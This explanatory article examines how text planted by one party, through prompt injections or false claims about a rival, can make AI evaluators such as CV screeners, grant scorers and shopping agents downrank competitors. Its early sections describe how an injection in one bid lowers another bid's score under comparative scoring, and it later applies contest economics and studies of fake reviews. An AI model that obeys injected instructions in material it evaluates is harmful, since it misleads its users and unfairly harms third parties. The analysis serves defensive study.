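# Planted content that makes AI evaluators reject or downrank a rival

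## How text planted by one party can lower an AI's verdict on another

An AI evaluator is a language model, or a system built on one, that scores, ranks, screens or recommends people, documents or products. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, research funders have tried them on grant proposals, and shopping assistants use them to pick one product out of many. Much of what an evaluator reads comes from people with a stake in the result, and some of them plant text meant to change the verdict. Planted text can make the evaluator reject or downrank a rival, although public discussion has mostly concerned people who use it in their own favour.

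In an invented example, two road-building firms, Alder and Birch, bid for a town's resurfacing contract. An official gives both bids to an AI evaluator at once and asks it to score each out of 100, with reasons. Judged on their merits, Alder's bid would get 81 and Birch's 76. But Birch's bid contains an instruction for the evaluator to mark Alder down. The evaluator gives Alder 58, with a few plausible remarks about Alder's schedule, and Birch wins with the same 76. Alder never sees Birch's bid, so it cannot tell from its own documents why it lost.

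Birch's passage is a prompt injection, which is text that a model should treat as material to read but obeys as an instruction. According to Rijo's *Explaining prompt injection* (2026), written for the advertising trade, the independent researcher Simon Willison proposed the name in September 2022. A self-promoting injection is meant to raise the verdict on the planter's own work, while a sabotage injection, like Birch's, is meant to lower the verdict on someone else's.

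### Why a model can take material for instructions

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV-screening tool. The developer writes an instruction to score the CV against the job's requirements, and the tool adds the candidate's CV underneath. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token is likely to come next. Nothing in that process separates the developer's instruction from an instruction written in the CV.

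In SQL injection, which exploits a similar flaw in older software, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing beforehand which part of a query is data, so the database cannot run that part, whatever it contains. David C knows of no equivalent for language models and thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes labels and delimiters around untrusted text as good practice but not a hard security boundary.

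Developers typically divide a current model's input into tagged sections, with one tag for the user's requests and another for outside material such as a web page. They intend the model to follow the requests and use the material only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how models represent these tags internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each kind of tag and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then gave it text whose style and tag disagreed. In one open model, style outweighed the tag. The classifier gave passages that sounded like the model's private reasoning but carried the user's tag an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text.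 Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion of style with source was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Models do not obey every instruction they read. When Ye and colleagues put ordinary injections into a web page, all but one of the models they tested followed them in at most 2% of trials. The exception, a small open model, followed them in 26%. The researchers suspect that much of the models' resistance comes from memorised attack patterns, which would make it unreliable against unfamiliar ones.

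Those trials concerned agents that leak files, which requires access to the files and some way of sending them out. An evaluator can do harm without either, just by giving a wrong verdict. David C advises builders to use ordinary, non-AI safeguards to limit what a model can do. This helps a lot with an agent that has a mailbox, but less with a system whose whole job is to produce a score, because a wrong number between 0 and 100 looks the same as a right one.

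### Instructions, false claims and fair criticism

Birch could also have put up a web page falsely stating that Alder's last three roads cracked within a year, and waited for the evaluator to find it. Planted false claims like this are untrue statements about a rival, published so that an AI evaluator will find and repeat them. They contain no instruction to the model.

The difference affects which defences work. A model malfunctions when it obeys a sabotage injection, because its user never asked for that. But if it lowers Alder's score after reading about cracked roads, it is doing its job with bad evidence. Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent that, so somebody has to check whether the roads cracked.

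A lot of honest publishing is also written for AI systems. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means publishing content so that AI systems mention or recommend something in their answers. It is no more dishonest in itself than writing a good brochure, but the same channels can carry false claims about a competitor just as easily.

Honest criticism is neither an injection nor a planted false claim, even if a rival loses the contract because of it. If a former client truthfully writes that Alder finished four months late, an evaluator ought to take that into account. The same goes for accurate comparative advertising, such as a table on Birch's website that gives both firms' true prices, even though Birch published it purely to win business. The test is whether the text contains an instruction to the model and whether its statements about the rival are untrue, regardless of motive. A true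 complaint that includes an instruction to the model is still a sabotage injection.

Opinions are harder to classify. A reviewer who sincerely finds Alder's work ugly and says so hasn't planted anything. But if Birch paid the reviewer to write the same sentence, the reviewer has misled readers about who is speaking, even if the sentence says nothing false about Alder.

### Separate and comparative scoring

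How much a bidder can hurt a rival depends partly on whether the evaluator reads the candidates separately or together. In separate scoring, it judges each candidate alone. In comparative scoring, it reads several together and ranks them or picks one. The town's evaluator returned two numbers, but its scoring was comparative because both bids were in its input.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, write the two methods as functions. Lightly simplified, separate scoring takes a task x and one candidate a and returns a number, in their experiments from 1 to 7:

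R(x, a) → s

The pairwise form of comparative scoring takes the task and two candidates, and returns the better one or a tie:

R(x, a, b) → a, b or tie

Anyone can sort separate scores into a ranking. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, averaged the models' scores for 2,267 applications to two UK research councils and converted them to ranks. So a ranked list does not show whether the model was ever given two candidates together.

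Comparing candidates directly has advantages, because scores given in isolation are hard to calibrate and blur small differences. Tripathi and colleagues gave four open models pairs of answers designed to be equal in quality. The models tied the answers 85% to 93% of the time when scoring them separately, but only 2% to 7% of the time when comparing them. Ties were the correct result in that test, but a buyer with one contract to award has to choose a winner.

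The drawback of comparing candidates side by side is that trivial differences may decide the winner. In another test, the same researchers took the answer that a model had ranked lower and rewrote it to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This flipped the verdict in about 35% of cases when the evaluator compared answers in pairs, against 9% when it scored them separately. These rewrites changed the tone of a candidate's own text and were not injections, so they support only the narrower point that irrelevant material influences an evaluator more when it reads candidates side by side.

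Scoring answers separately and comparing them in pairs can give different results. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents AI judges that give one answer a lower score than another and then prefer it when they compare the two. It also documents circular preferences, with A over B, B over C and C over A. A buyer who switches to separate scoring for safety should expect some results to change even where nobody has planted anything.

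### Three places where a rival's text meets the evaluator

The most direct place for a party to plant such text is its own submission. Under comparative scoring, Birch's bid and Alder's bid are in the same input, so a passage in Birch's can affect the verdict on Alder's. Birch can do this without access to Alder's papers, as long as both bids are in the same batch.

Planted text can also reach the evaluator through material attached to the target. Many evaluators read material that the candidate didn't write, such as product reviews, comments on a draft, and references from former clients or employers. A rival, or somebody acting for one, may have written some of it. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), which introduces StakeBench, a test of AI shopping agents, names product reviews and metadata fields (descriptive data attached to a listing) as channels that an attacker could plausibly control.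 In the test, the shopper gives the agent a task and cannot intervene until the agent has finished. Rijo describes one failure that the benchmark revealed, in which the shopper still gets an acceptable recommendation but a competing seller loses out. The shopper then has no reason to complain, and the seller may never find out.

The third place is any outside page or document that an AI system fetches before it answers, a step called retrieval. An evaluator that looks up Alder's record may land on a page that Birch wrote. Rijo traces the general finding to February 2023, when Kai Greshake and five co-authors showed that instructions in retrieved content could compromise applications the attacker had never accessed. Retrieval lets in planted false claims as easily as injected instructions. The planter does not have to take part in the competition by submitting a bid or have an account on a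 review site.

Scoring each bid separately keeps the rival's submission out of the input. Alder's score becomes R(x, a), which does not include Birch's bid, b, so no wording in b can change the result. David C quotes a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that leads to the same design: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Birch has no right to grade Alder, so a model reading Birch's bid should have no power over Alder's grade. The protection holds only if each run starts fresh. A system that keeps earlier bids in memory lets the rival's text back in, and so does one that scores bids one at a time and then compares a shortlist side by side.

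An evaluator that also reads attachments m and retrieved web pages w computes R(x, a, m, w). Birch may have written part of m or w, and scoring Alder alone does not remove that text.

It also does not stop Birch from cheating to raise its own score. If a self-promoting injection lifts Birch from 76 to 95, Alder loses the contract even though its own score is still 81. A sabotage injection would instead have lowered the AI's judgement of Alder's work.

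### Where AI evaluators are in use

In April 2026, SHRM, the American association for human-resources staff, reported on research with 1,908 HR professionals. It found that 39% of organisations used AI somewhere in HR and 27% used it in recruiting, where screening and matching CVs was among the most common tasks. In Britain, CIPD's *Resourcing and talent planning 2026* (2026) still describes adoption of many recruitment technologies as fairly limited.

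The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Key findings* describe tools that score and rank candidates from CVs and written applications, usually before any direct human contact. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on decisions without meaningful human involvement. Because the employers volunteered, this is better evidence of how the tools fit into hiring than of how common they are. If an employer has each CV scored alone, text planted in one applicant's CV can't affect another applicant's score. Planted text could still reach the tool through references or a web search on the candidate's name.

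Research funders disagree about whether to use AI evaluators. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) describes a cybersecurity call in which AI removed half the applications before anyone had read them. The call was funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's national research funding agency. After a backlash, CRANE, the body responsible for the call, promised to reassess every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). UKRI plans to explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with a retrospective trial. *Funding by Algorithm*, a 2025 handbook for funders, includes a case study of the "La Caixa" Foundation, which has used AI to score proposals before peer review.

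Yusuf suggests that model scores might help identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection. Something similar caused the uproar over the cybersecurity call. The best of the six models tested had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, slightly below the reviewers' average of 0.24 with one another (1 would be perfect agreement).

The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers from using AI to assess a proposal's merit, or to summarise it so that they don't have to read it, even on their own computers. Reviewers may still use AI to search for information on a proposal's topic if they verify the results, so AI can bring web pages into a review, but a person judges the proposal. If a funder lets a model score proposals one at a time, a rival's proposal cannot affect the score, but supporting letters, referees' comments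 and web pages can if the system reads them.

It is unclear how many buyers in procurement, the setting of the Alder and Birch case, let a language model score bids. Tenders suit comparative scoring because the buyer has all the bids at once and wants one winner. If the buyer puts them into a single request, text planted in one bid can lower the score of another. The other two openings for planted text, client references and searches on a bidder's record, remain even if the buyer scores each bid separately.

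The estimates of AI use in reviewing scientific papers are older. *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) cites work which found that language models had substantially influenced between 6.5% and 16.9% of reviews at four AI conferences. It also cites an estimate that reviewers had AI help with at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. Both models and reviewers' habits have changed since then, so these figures are a poor guide to present use. A reviewer who pastes one paper into a chatbot is doing separate scoring, and a competitor's manuscript enters only if the model searches for related work and fetches it. Comments from other reviewers, or from the public where a venue allows them, are attached material, and competitors can write some of these comments.

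AI search and shopping assistants are exposed to all three routes. Rijo reports that in July 2026 Google released an agent that books travel and completes forms without supervision. Agents that do commercial work on the web read reviews, seller listings and comment fields. An assistant usually has to read about several products to recommend one, so its input includes listings from competing sellers. A competitor may also have written some of the reviews on the target's own page. A funder or an employer could switch off retrieval, but these assistants rely on it for their information.

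## When harming a rival pays more than promoting oneself

Birch could have planted text praising its own bid instead of text running down Alder's. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1980s as part of the theory of contests, in which several parties spend money or effort on winning a prize and the losers do not get their outlay back. Job interviews, research funding applications and lobbying all fit the description. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the field, use "effort" for whatever raises a contestant's own chance of winning and "sabotage" for a deliberate, costly act that damages a rival's. They write a contestant's expected payoff, lightly simplified, as

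payoff = w + p(e, s) × Δw − c(e, s)

Here w is what a loser gets, Δw is how much more a winner gets, and p is the chance of winning. Both p and the cost c depend on effort e and sabotage s. A contestant who sabotages does so until a little more sabotage would add as much to the cost as to the expected winnings.

### Pay gaps, numbers and strong rivals

In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) considered employees whose pay depends on how they compare with their colleagues. Each can work harder or put effort into reducing a colleague's output, and a wider gap between the winner's pay and the losers' encourages both. Lazear's main result is that narrowing the gap somewhat is efficient because it reduces the harm colleagues do to one another, although it also weakens the incentive to work. In another overview, also called *Sabotage in Contests* (2013), Amegashie judges that narrower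 gaps are likely to be worthwhile in organisations where destructive behaviour is already common. A town that split its resurfacing work between two firms would narrow the gap in a similar way.

*Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) models lobbying groups that can spend money on promoting their own cause or on undermining a particular rival. Weakening one rival also helps every other group, so the more groups there are, the smaller the share of the benefit that goes to the one that paid for it. Konrad concludes that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, more likely when there are few contestants.

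Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, asked who gets attacked. Employees compete for one promotion, which goes to whoever has the highest output:

output = a × x − g(attacks) + luck

Ability a multiplies effort x, and g is the total damage from rivals' attacks, with each further attack adding less. Employees also differ in how good they are at sabotage. Chen finds that abler employees attract more attacks, because attacking someone who would have lost anyway gains the attacker nothing. The ablest employee therefore may not have the best chance of promotion.

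*Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2006) models a contest among at least three people who know one another's abilities, in which the damage from different attackers adds up. Everyone sabotages the most dangerous rival most heavily, which brings the contestants' chances of winning closer together. In the simplest version, these chances become equal and luck alone determines the winner. The ablest contestants may foresee this and stay out, leaving the organiser to choose among weaker candidates.

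### A worked example

Suppose n contestants with equal weight in the evaluator's judgement compete for one prize, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total weight. Economists call this a Tullock contest. Each contestant starts with a chance of 1/n. Removing one rival raises a contestant's chance to 1/(n−1). Doubling its own weight instead gives it two shares out of n+1, or a chance of 2/(n+1). The gains below are in percentage points.

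| Contestants | Starting chance | Gain from removing one rival | Gain from doubling own weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 25% | 8.3 | 15 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.1 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.0025 | 0.5 |

The two columns are equal at three contestants because doubling one's own weight has the same effect as halving the combined weight of one's rivals. Removing one of two equal rivals halves that combined weight, while removing one of nine reduces it by only a ninth.

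When sabotage removes one contestant from a field of ten, the target's 10% chance is split among the remaining nine, who gain 1.1 points each. The saboteur takes all the risk, but the other eight benefit just as much. Chowdhury and Gürtler therefore describe sabotage as a public good for everyone except its target. Like other public goods, it tends to be undersupplied, because each contestant would prefer that someone else provide it. Self-promotion benefits only the promoter, who gains the full 8.2 points while the nine rivals lose 0.9 each.

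The comparison favours sabotage in one respect, because it sets removing a rival completely against only doubling one's own weight. If Birch only halved Alder's weight in a two-way race, Birch's chance would rise from 50% to 66.7%, the same as if it had doubled its own weight.

Chance also plays a large part in a Tullock contest. If the evaluator instead always picks the highest score, Birch at 76 can beat Alder at 81 by adding six points to its own score or taking six off Alder's. With four bids ahead of it, Birch would have to lower all four scores, but it could still win by raising its own far enough. Beviá and Corchón (2024) point out in *Sabotage* that contests which respond strongly to effort may create a strong incentive for sabotage. An evaluator that reliably detects small differences in quality would therefore make small acts of sabotage more worthwhile.

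A fixed rating scale limits how much self-promotion can raise a score and how much sabotage can lower one. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) models contestants who rate one another's entries from 0 to 1. An entry worth 0.8 can gain at most 0.2 from a dishonest top mark but can lose 0.8 from a dishonest zero. Weak contestants therefore gain most from promoting themselves, and strong ones are the most rewarding targets. Strong contestants also have more reason than weak ones to sabotage, because sabotage helps bystanders too, and this dilutes a strong saboteur's gain less than a weak one's.

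### Applicant pools, shortlists, tenders and search answers

In a pool of 200 equal job applicants, getting one rival rejected would raise an applicant's chance of being chosen by about 1 in 40,000, while doubling their own weight would raise it by about 1 in 200. Applicants also rarely know who their rivals are. The theory therefore predicts that applicants will use injections to promote themselves and will very rarely sabotage rivals.

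Once an applicant reaches a final three, removing a rival raises their chance of being hired as much as doubling their own weight would. On a shortlist of four, doubling their own weight still raises it by nearly twice as much as removing a rival. Finalists are also more likely to know who their rivals are, as Münster's model assumes, and an employer is more likely to have them compared side by side.

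The incentive for sabotage is strongest in a tender with two equal bidders, where removing the rival raises a bidder's chance of winning by 50 percentage points and doubling its own weight raises it by only 16.7. There are also no other bidders to share the benefit. Bidders often do not know how many others are competing, but one that thinks it has either one rival or nine would still gain more on average from removing a rival if it puts the chance of a two-way race above about 18%. However, a buyer left with one credible bid might cancel the tender. If the town would cancel more than a third of the time once Alder was out, Birch would do better to double its own weight. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that every model of sabotage they reviewed assumes a fixed overall chance that somebody wins.

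Suppose an assistant names three products in a search answer, picking them one at a time from those remaining, with probability proportional to their weight. If there are four equal products, each has a 75% chance of being mentioned. Removing a rival raises a product's chance by 25 points, to 100%, while doubling its own weight raises it by 15. With five equal products, removing a rival adds 15 points and doubling adds 20. Sabotage is therefore more effective than doubling only when the answer would leave out just one product.

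A product that is already among the three the assistant names has less to gain from the removal of one of the other two. The assistant will probably replace the removed product with the next one, so the shopper still sees three. The product that moved up then benefits most, and its maker may have had nothing to do with the attack.

Hsueh finds in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* that extra prizes can also redirect sabotage towards weaker opponents, which helps strong contestants be selected. But if most shoppers buy whatever the assistant names first, the contest is closer to one with a single prize, and the favourite is again the natural target.

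### What the example leaves out

Real contestants are rarely equal. Suppose ten firms bid, one with a weight of 11 and the other nine with a weight of 1 each. The favourite has a 55% chance of winning and each of the others has 5%. A small firm that removes the favourite raises its chance to 11.1%, whereas doubling its own weight would raise it only to 9.5%. In a Tullock contest, removing a rival beats doubling one's own weight if that rival holds more than half of all the rivals' weight. The other eight small firms still get the same benefit without doing anything, but the saboteur's own share is now large enough to be tempting. Having many rivals therefore gives a dominant bidder little protection. In T-shirt design contests with an average of 407 entries, Riedl and colleagues found that sabotage came mainly from skilled designers and targeted other skilled designers.

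Konrad's argument also depends on each act of sabotage harming only one rival. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a laboratory experiment in which sabotage reduced the output of all opponents at once, and group size made no difference. Comparative scoring puts all the bids in one input, so a large field may protect bidders less than Konrad's model implies.

The example also ignores the cost of getting caught. Suppose that the only penalty is disqualification and that the buyer detects the planter with probability d. Removing one equal rival then pays only if

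(1 − d)/(n − 1) > 1/n, which simplifies to d < 1/n

Sabotage becomes pointless at a 10% risk of detection with ten contestants and at 50% with two. Doubling one's own weight becomes pointless at 45% with ten contestants and at 25% with two. Fines, lawsuits and exclusion from later tenders would lower all these thresholds, as would a guilty conscience, which both Riedl and colleagues and Chowdhury and Gürtler list among the drawbacks of sabotage.

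A firm that attacks a rival may also face retaliation. Laboratory studies in Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey found that contestants retaliate against saboteurs and that the prospect of retaliation deters attacks. But victims have to know who attacked them and must meet the attacker again. Alder never sees Birch's bid, so it doesn't know whom to blame. Two firms that compete for the same town's roads every year do meet again, however. If both start planting text, they may end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by attacking regardless of what the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked.

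It is also usually harder to reach a rival than to edit one's own submission. Lazear suggested keeping contestants apart for this reason. Amegashie recounts that AT&T, before its break-up, usually chose its president from the heads of its subsidiaries, because candidates who worked together at head office seemed to sabotage one another more. Scoring bids separately keeps bidders apart in a similar way. Münster's model predicts that "easy victims", contestants who are easier to reach than others, suffer more sabotage and win less often. A seller whose product page accepts anonymous reviews might be an easy victim, even if no competitor considers its product the most dangerous rival.

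Some people would harm a rival even at a loss. Chowdhury and Gürtler distinguish sabotage, which aims at material gain, from nastiness, which need not bring any. Someone who plants content out of spite has no reason to care how many bystanders benefit. Stäbler (2024), in *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty*, tested a version of Konrad's model in the laboratory. Sabotage fell as groups grew, as predicted, but groups of three to five still sabotaged more than the model implied. Stäbler suggests that spite or the joy of winning may explain this, and doubts that sabotage is necessarily limited to small groups.

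The opposite mistake is to assume that anyone with a motive will act on it. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Competition penalty*, found that observers overestimate how much competitors sabotage one another. Observers think more about the prize a competitor could win than about the competitor's wish to look capable. A motive is therefore weak evidence that a losing bidder's rival planted content, even in a two-bidder tender, where the incentive to sabotage is strongest.

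## Sabotage of ratings and rankings before AI evaluators

People could lower a rival's rating long before language models acted as judges. Economists have given students the chance to do this in laboratory experiments and have looked for signs of it in hotel and restaurant reviews. Computer scientists have tested how far fake users can push a product down in a recommender system. In the laboratory studies, the saboteurs were usually also the judges. Birch has to influence a judge it does not control, so it is more like a hotel owner who posts a fake negative review of a neighbouring hotel.

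### Competitors who grade one another

In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) had 160 students, in sessions of eight, prepare letters for half an hour. Each student printed letters, addressed the envelopes by hand and put them in a box. The students then counted the envelopes in each rival's box and rated the quality of one of them from 0 to 1. An experimenter did the same. The researchers also hired a US Postal Service letter carrier, who had no stake in the result, to count and rate the envelopes again.

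Some students earned a piece rate of one dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others competed in a tournament, which added a $25 bonus for the highest producer. In one version of the tournament, only the experimenter's assessment counted. In the other, pay and the bonus depended on the average of eight assessments, seven of them by rivals.

| Pay scheme | Envelopes finished | Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | Adjusted for quality by rivals |
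|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Bonus, rivals' marks don't count | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Bonus, rivals' marks count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When their marks counted, rivals credited one another with about two fewer envelopes than the letter carrier did, or roughly a fifth less. They also marked one another down by almost one envelope when they had nothing to gain, though this result is only marginally significant. The researchers attributed it to an emotional response to competition.

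Only 9 of about 280 counts were zero, although a student who cared only about the bonus would have reported zero for everybody. Students mainly undercounted rivals who had produced more than they had, which fits Chen's prediction that abler contestants attract more attacks. They were more willing to mark down quality, where a low mark is easier to defend. Even a rival with the same output got a quality mark about 0.19 below the letter carrier's.

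The threat of sabotage also made students work less. They finished 2.5 fewer envelopes than in the tournament where rivals' marks did not count. Only 60% expected an honest count, and the fall in quality-adjusted output disappeared once the researchers controlled for this. But the researchers asked about expectations after the work, so some students may have blamed their rivals for a poor performance. Carpenter and colleagues published the study in the *American Economic Review* in 2010.

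*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) tested Lazear's argument that a wider pay gap encourages both work and sabotage. In the experiment, 336 students played 30 rounds in groups of one employer and three workers. In each round the employer chose the pay gap, and each worker then chose levels of effort (0 to 100) and sabotage (0 to 50), both of which cost the worker money.

output = own effort + luck − sabotage by the other two workers

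The worker with the highest output won the larger prize. If workers care only about money, sabotage should equal a twelfth of the pay gap, so there should be none under equal pay, where it gains a worker nothing. Sabotage rose with the gap, but only about half as steeply as predicted. It averaged 11.0 when there was a larger prize to win, and still averaged 5.7 under equal pay.

Those figures come from sessions with neutral instructions, in which workers chose "number A" and "number B". When the instructions used the words employers, employees, work and sabotage, average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1. The researchers changed several words at once, so the word "sabotage" may not explain the whole drop. Letting the whole group exchange messages cut the average to 4.4, but this benefit disappeared in the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect. *Sabotage in Tournaments*,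 as published in 2011, links the effect of messages to agreements on flatter pay. Employers chose the pay gaps, so the gaps were not random. Each act of sabotage hit both rivals equally, so the results cannot show whom a saboteur would single out.

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) came closer to a real selection process in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, an experiment in which people drew images, submitted them to exhibitions and reviewed one another's work. According to The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, written by one of the researchers, 144 participants each rated three images per round from 0 to 10, without knowing who had drawn them. In one condition, every exhibited image earned a fixed reward. In the competitive condition, the successful artists shared the reward, so a reviewer who had entered the same exhibition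 gained from keeping others out.

Some reviewers deliberately marked down images that competed directly with their own. They could do this despite anonymity because they only needed to know which exhibition an image was competing for. Competition made the images more varied and innovative, but reviewers agreed less with one another. The researchers had 620 outsiders rate the images. By those ratings, reviewers rejected many more good images when there was competition and accepted more poor ones when there was not.

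Evidence from real peer review is harder to interpret. *An Examination of Sources of Peer-Review Bias*, published in *Psychological Science*, analyses 7,383 sets of ratings for 1,983 posters submitted to three annual conferences. Reviewers who had submitted their own posters gave lower ratings than those who had not. They may have wanted to hurt the competition, or they may have thought highly of their own work and found other people's disappointing by comparison. The study tested hypotheses from research on the second tendency.

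### Fake reviews of hotels and restaurants

Because researchers have no list of fake reviews, *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compares two travel sites with different posting rules rather than trying to identify individual fakes. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked a night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. This made fake reviews cheaper to post on TripAdvisor.

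In October 2011 they collected the reviews of 2,931 hotels in mid-sized and large US cities. One- and two-star reviews made up 25% of the average hotel's reviews on TripAdvisor and 15% on Expedia. That gap proves nothing by itself, because TripAdvisor might simply attract fussier guests. So they asked whether the gap was wider for hotels with a competitor within half a kilometre:

excess = (TripAdvisor share − Expedia share) with a neighbour − (TripAdvisor share − Expedia share) without one

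If TripAdvisor's users are harsher towards all hotels, the harshness appears in both brackets and cancels out. If hotels with neighbours are worse, guests on both sites should notice, so that cancels out too. This leaves an excess of bad reviews that appears only where faking is easy and a competitor is near.

The excess was 1.9 percentage points for hotels with any neighbour, but its size depended on who owned the neighbour. It was 4.7 points for hotels next to an independent hotel with a small owner, or about six extra bad reviews for a hotel with the average total of 120. For hotels next to a chain hotel whose owner had many properties, the estimated excess was only about half a point. Mayzlin and colleagues had predicted this difference because a fake review helps only one hotel, while an owner caught posting one may be penalised at every hotel in the group. They cite an Irish case in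 which TripAdvisor acted against a whole hotel group after an executive at one of its hotels solicited positive reviews.

Independent hotels with small owners also had about seven more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor than chain hotels with large owners. This evidence of self-promotion is weaker than the evidence of sabotage, because TripAdvisor's users may like small independent hotels more than Expedia's users do. That objection is much less plausible for the neighbour results, since TripAdvisor's users would have to dislike a hotel because of who owned the one next door, which guests can rarely find out. When the researchers removed all their controls for hotel characteristics, the estimates for self-promotion roughly doubled, which suggests that differences between hotels explained part of them. The basic neighbour estimate became smaller without the controls.

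Mayzlin and colleagues also repeated the analysis with Orbitz, another booking site, in place of Expedia, and found a similar pattern, though some of the effects were smaller. The results were weaker when they used only reviews by people who had posted once, even though those reviews might seem the most likely to be fake. TripAdvisor may have removed some of them, and a careful faker would avoid looking like a one-time reviewer. The method measures only differences between kinds of hotel, so it cannot give the total number of fakes, and the study did not measure whether hotels lost bookings because of the bad reviews.

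The paper includes a model of two competing firms that bears on the choice between sabotage and self-promotion. Each firm can post fake praise of itself and fake criticism of its rival:

fake praise = p / (2δt)

fake criticism = p / (2γt)

Here p is the firm's price, and t measures how strongly customers prefer one firm over the other for reasons other than quality. The expected damage from getting caught is δ for praise and γ for criticism. With only two firms, praise and criticism of equal strength move the same number of customers, so the mix depends only on how risky each is relative to the other. If getting caught criticizing a rival does twice as much damage as getting caught praising itself, the firm will post half as much criticism as praise.

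Customers in this model know that firms have an incentive to post fake reviews, and they discount the reviews correctly. Firms post fakes anyway, because customers would assume that a firm with ordinary-looking reviews had faked some of them and was very bad. An AI evaluator that takes reviews at face value would not discount them, so the firm that posts more fakes would gain.

In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) studied restaurant reviews on Yelp, using those that the site's automatic filter had set aside as suspicious as a stand-in for fakes. The filter had caught about 16% of restaurant reviews, and these tended to be more extreme than the rest. Restaurants received more suspicious negative reviews when they came under stronger competition. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones were more likely to have suspicious positive reviews, and chains had fewer of them.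 Luca and Zervas also examined businesses that a Yelp sting had caught soliciting fake reviews, and the results supported their main findings.

The Yelp study's measure depends on the accuracy of Yelp's filter. A filter that flags extreme opinions will also flag some genuine reviews from furious customers. The hotel study does not depend on a filter, and it still found more bad reviews for hotels near competitors, so the agreement between the two is reassuring. Neither study can establish who wrote a particular review, so a hotel with suspiciously many bad reviews could not use these statistics alone to accuse its neighbour.

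### Push and nuke attacks on recommender systems

Many shopping and film sites recommend items by collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Researchers who study attacks on these systems say that fake users "push" an item when they raise its predicted rating and "nuke" it when they lower it. Lam and Riedl (2004) discuss both attacks in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* and cite earlier experiments by O'Mahony and colleagues in which both succeeded.

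*Attacks on collaborative recommender systems*, a set of slides for a textbook, gives a small example of such an attack. A simple system predicts Alice's rating of a product by copying the rating of the user most like her. That user gave it 2 out of 5, so the system predicts a 2. An attacker then adds a fake user whose other ratings are even closer to Alice's and who gives the product a 5, which raises the prediction to 5. If the fake user had given it a 1 instead, the prediction would have fallen by only one point.

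The slides describe push and nuke attacks as technically the same but not always equally effective. In Alice's case, the difference comes from the limits of the rating scale, because a product rated 2 has more room to rise than to fall. Scale limits have the same effect in Riedl, Grad and Lettl's model of design contests.

Lam and Riedl added fake users to a large set of film ratings, in batches of 25 to 100, and tested two algorithms, one that looks for similar users and one that looks for items that attract similar ratings. They also distinguished predicting a rating from producing a list of recommendations. A user who sees only the top ten will not notice a changed prediction for the film in 500th place, so a nuke attack can take sales only from an item that would otherwise have reached the list. A push attack on an obscure item has to lift it past hundreds of others, whereas a nuke attack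 on the item in tenth place may need to lower it only slightly.

Operators may find either kind of attack hard to notice because they usually monitor a system by its average error across all items, and an attack on one film among thousands barely changes that average. Lam and Riedl concluded that operators needed new ways to detect attacks. In *Classification Features for Attack Detection*, Williams (2006) worked on telling fake user profiles from real ones and gave separate examples for push and nuke attacks. Much of the later research dealt only with push attacks, so which direction is easier to detect has had less attention than how to detect attacks at all.

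A successful attack can also bias the ratings of honest users. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment in which people shifted their ratings towards a manipulated system's predictions. An attack that lowered a film's predicted rating could therefore lead real users to rate it low, and their ratings would remain after the operator deleted the fake users.

### From many judges to one model

The findings about motives should also apply to AI evaluators, because the people who might plant text are the same kind of people as those studied. Competitors marked rivals down when they stood to gain, targeted whoever was ahead, and distorted judgments of quality more than counts. That suggests a saboteur would be more likely to call Alder's plans careless than to misstate its price. An evaluator that searches the open web reads material that anyone can post, as on TripAdvisor. Restricting it to reviews from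 verified clients, as on Expedia, would help but would leave it with less information, since the average hotel had nearly three times as many reviews on TripAdvisor as on Expedia.

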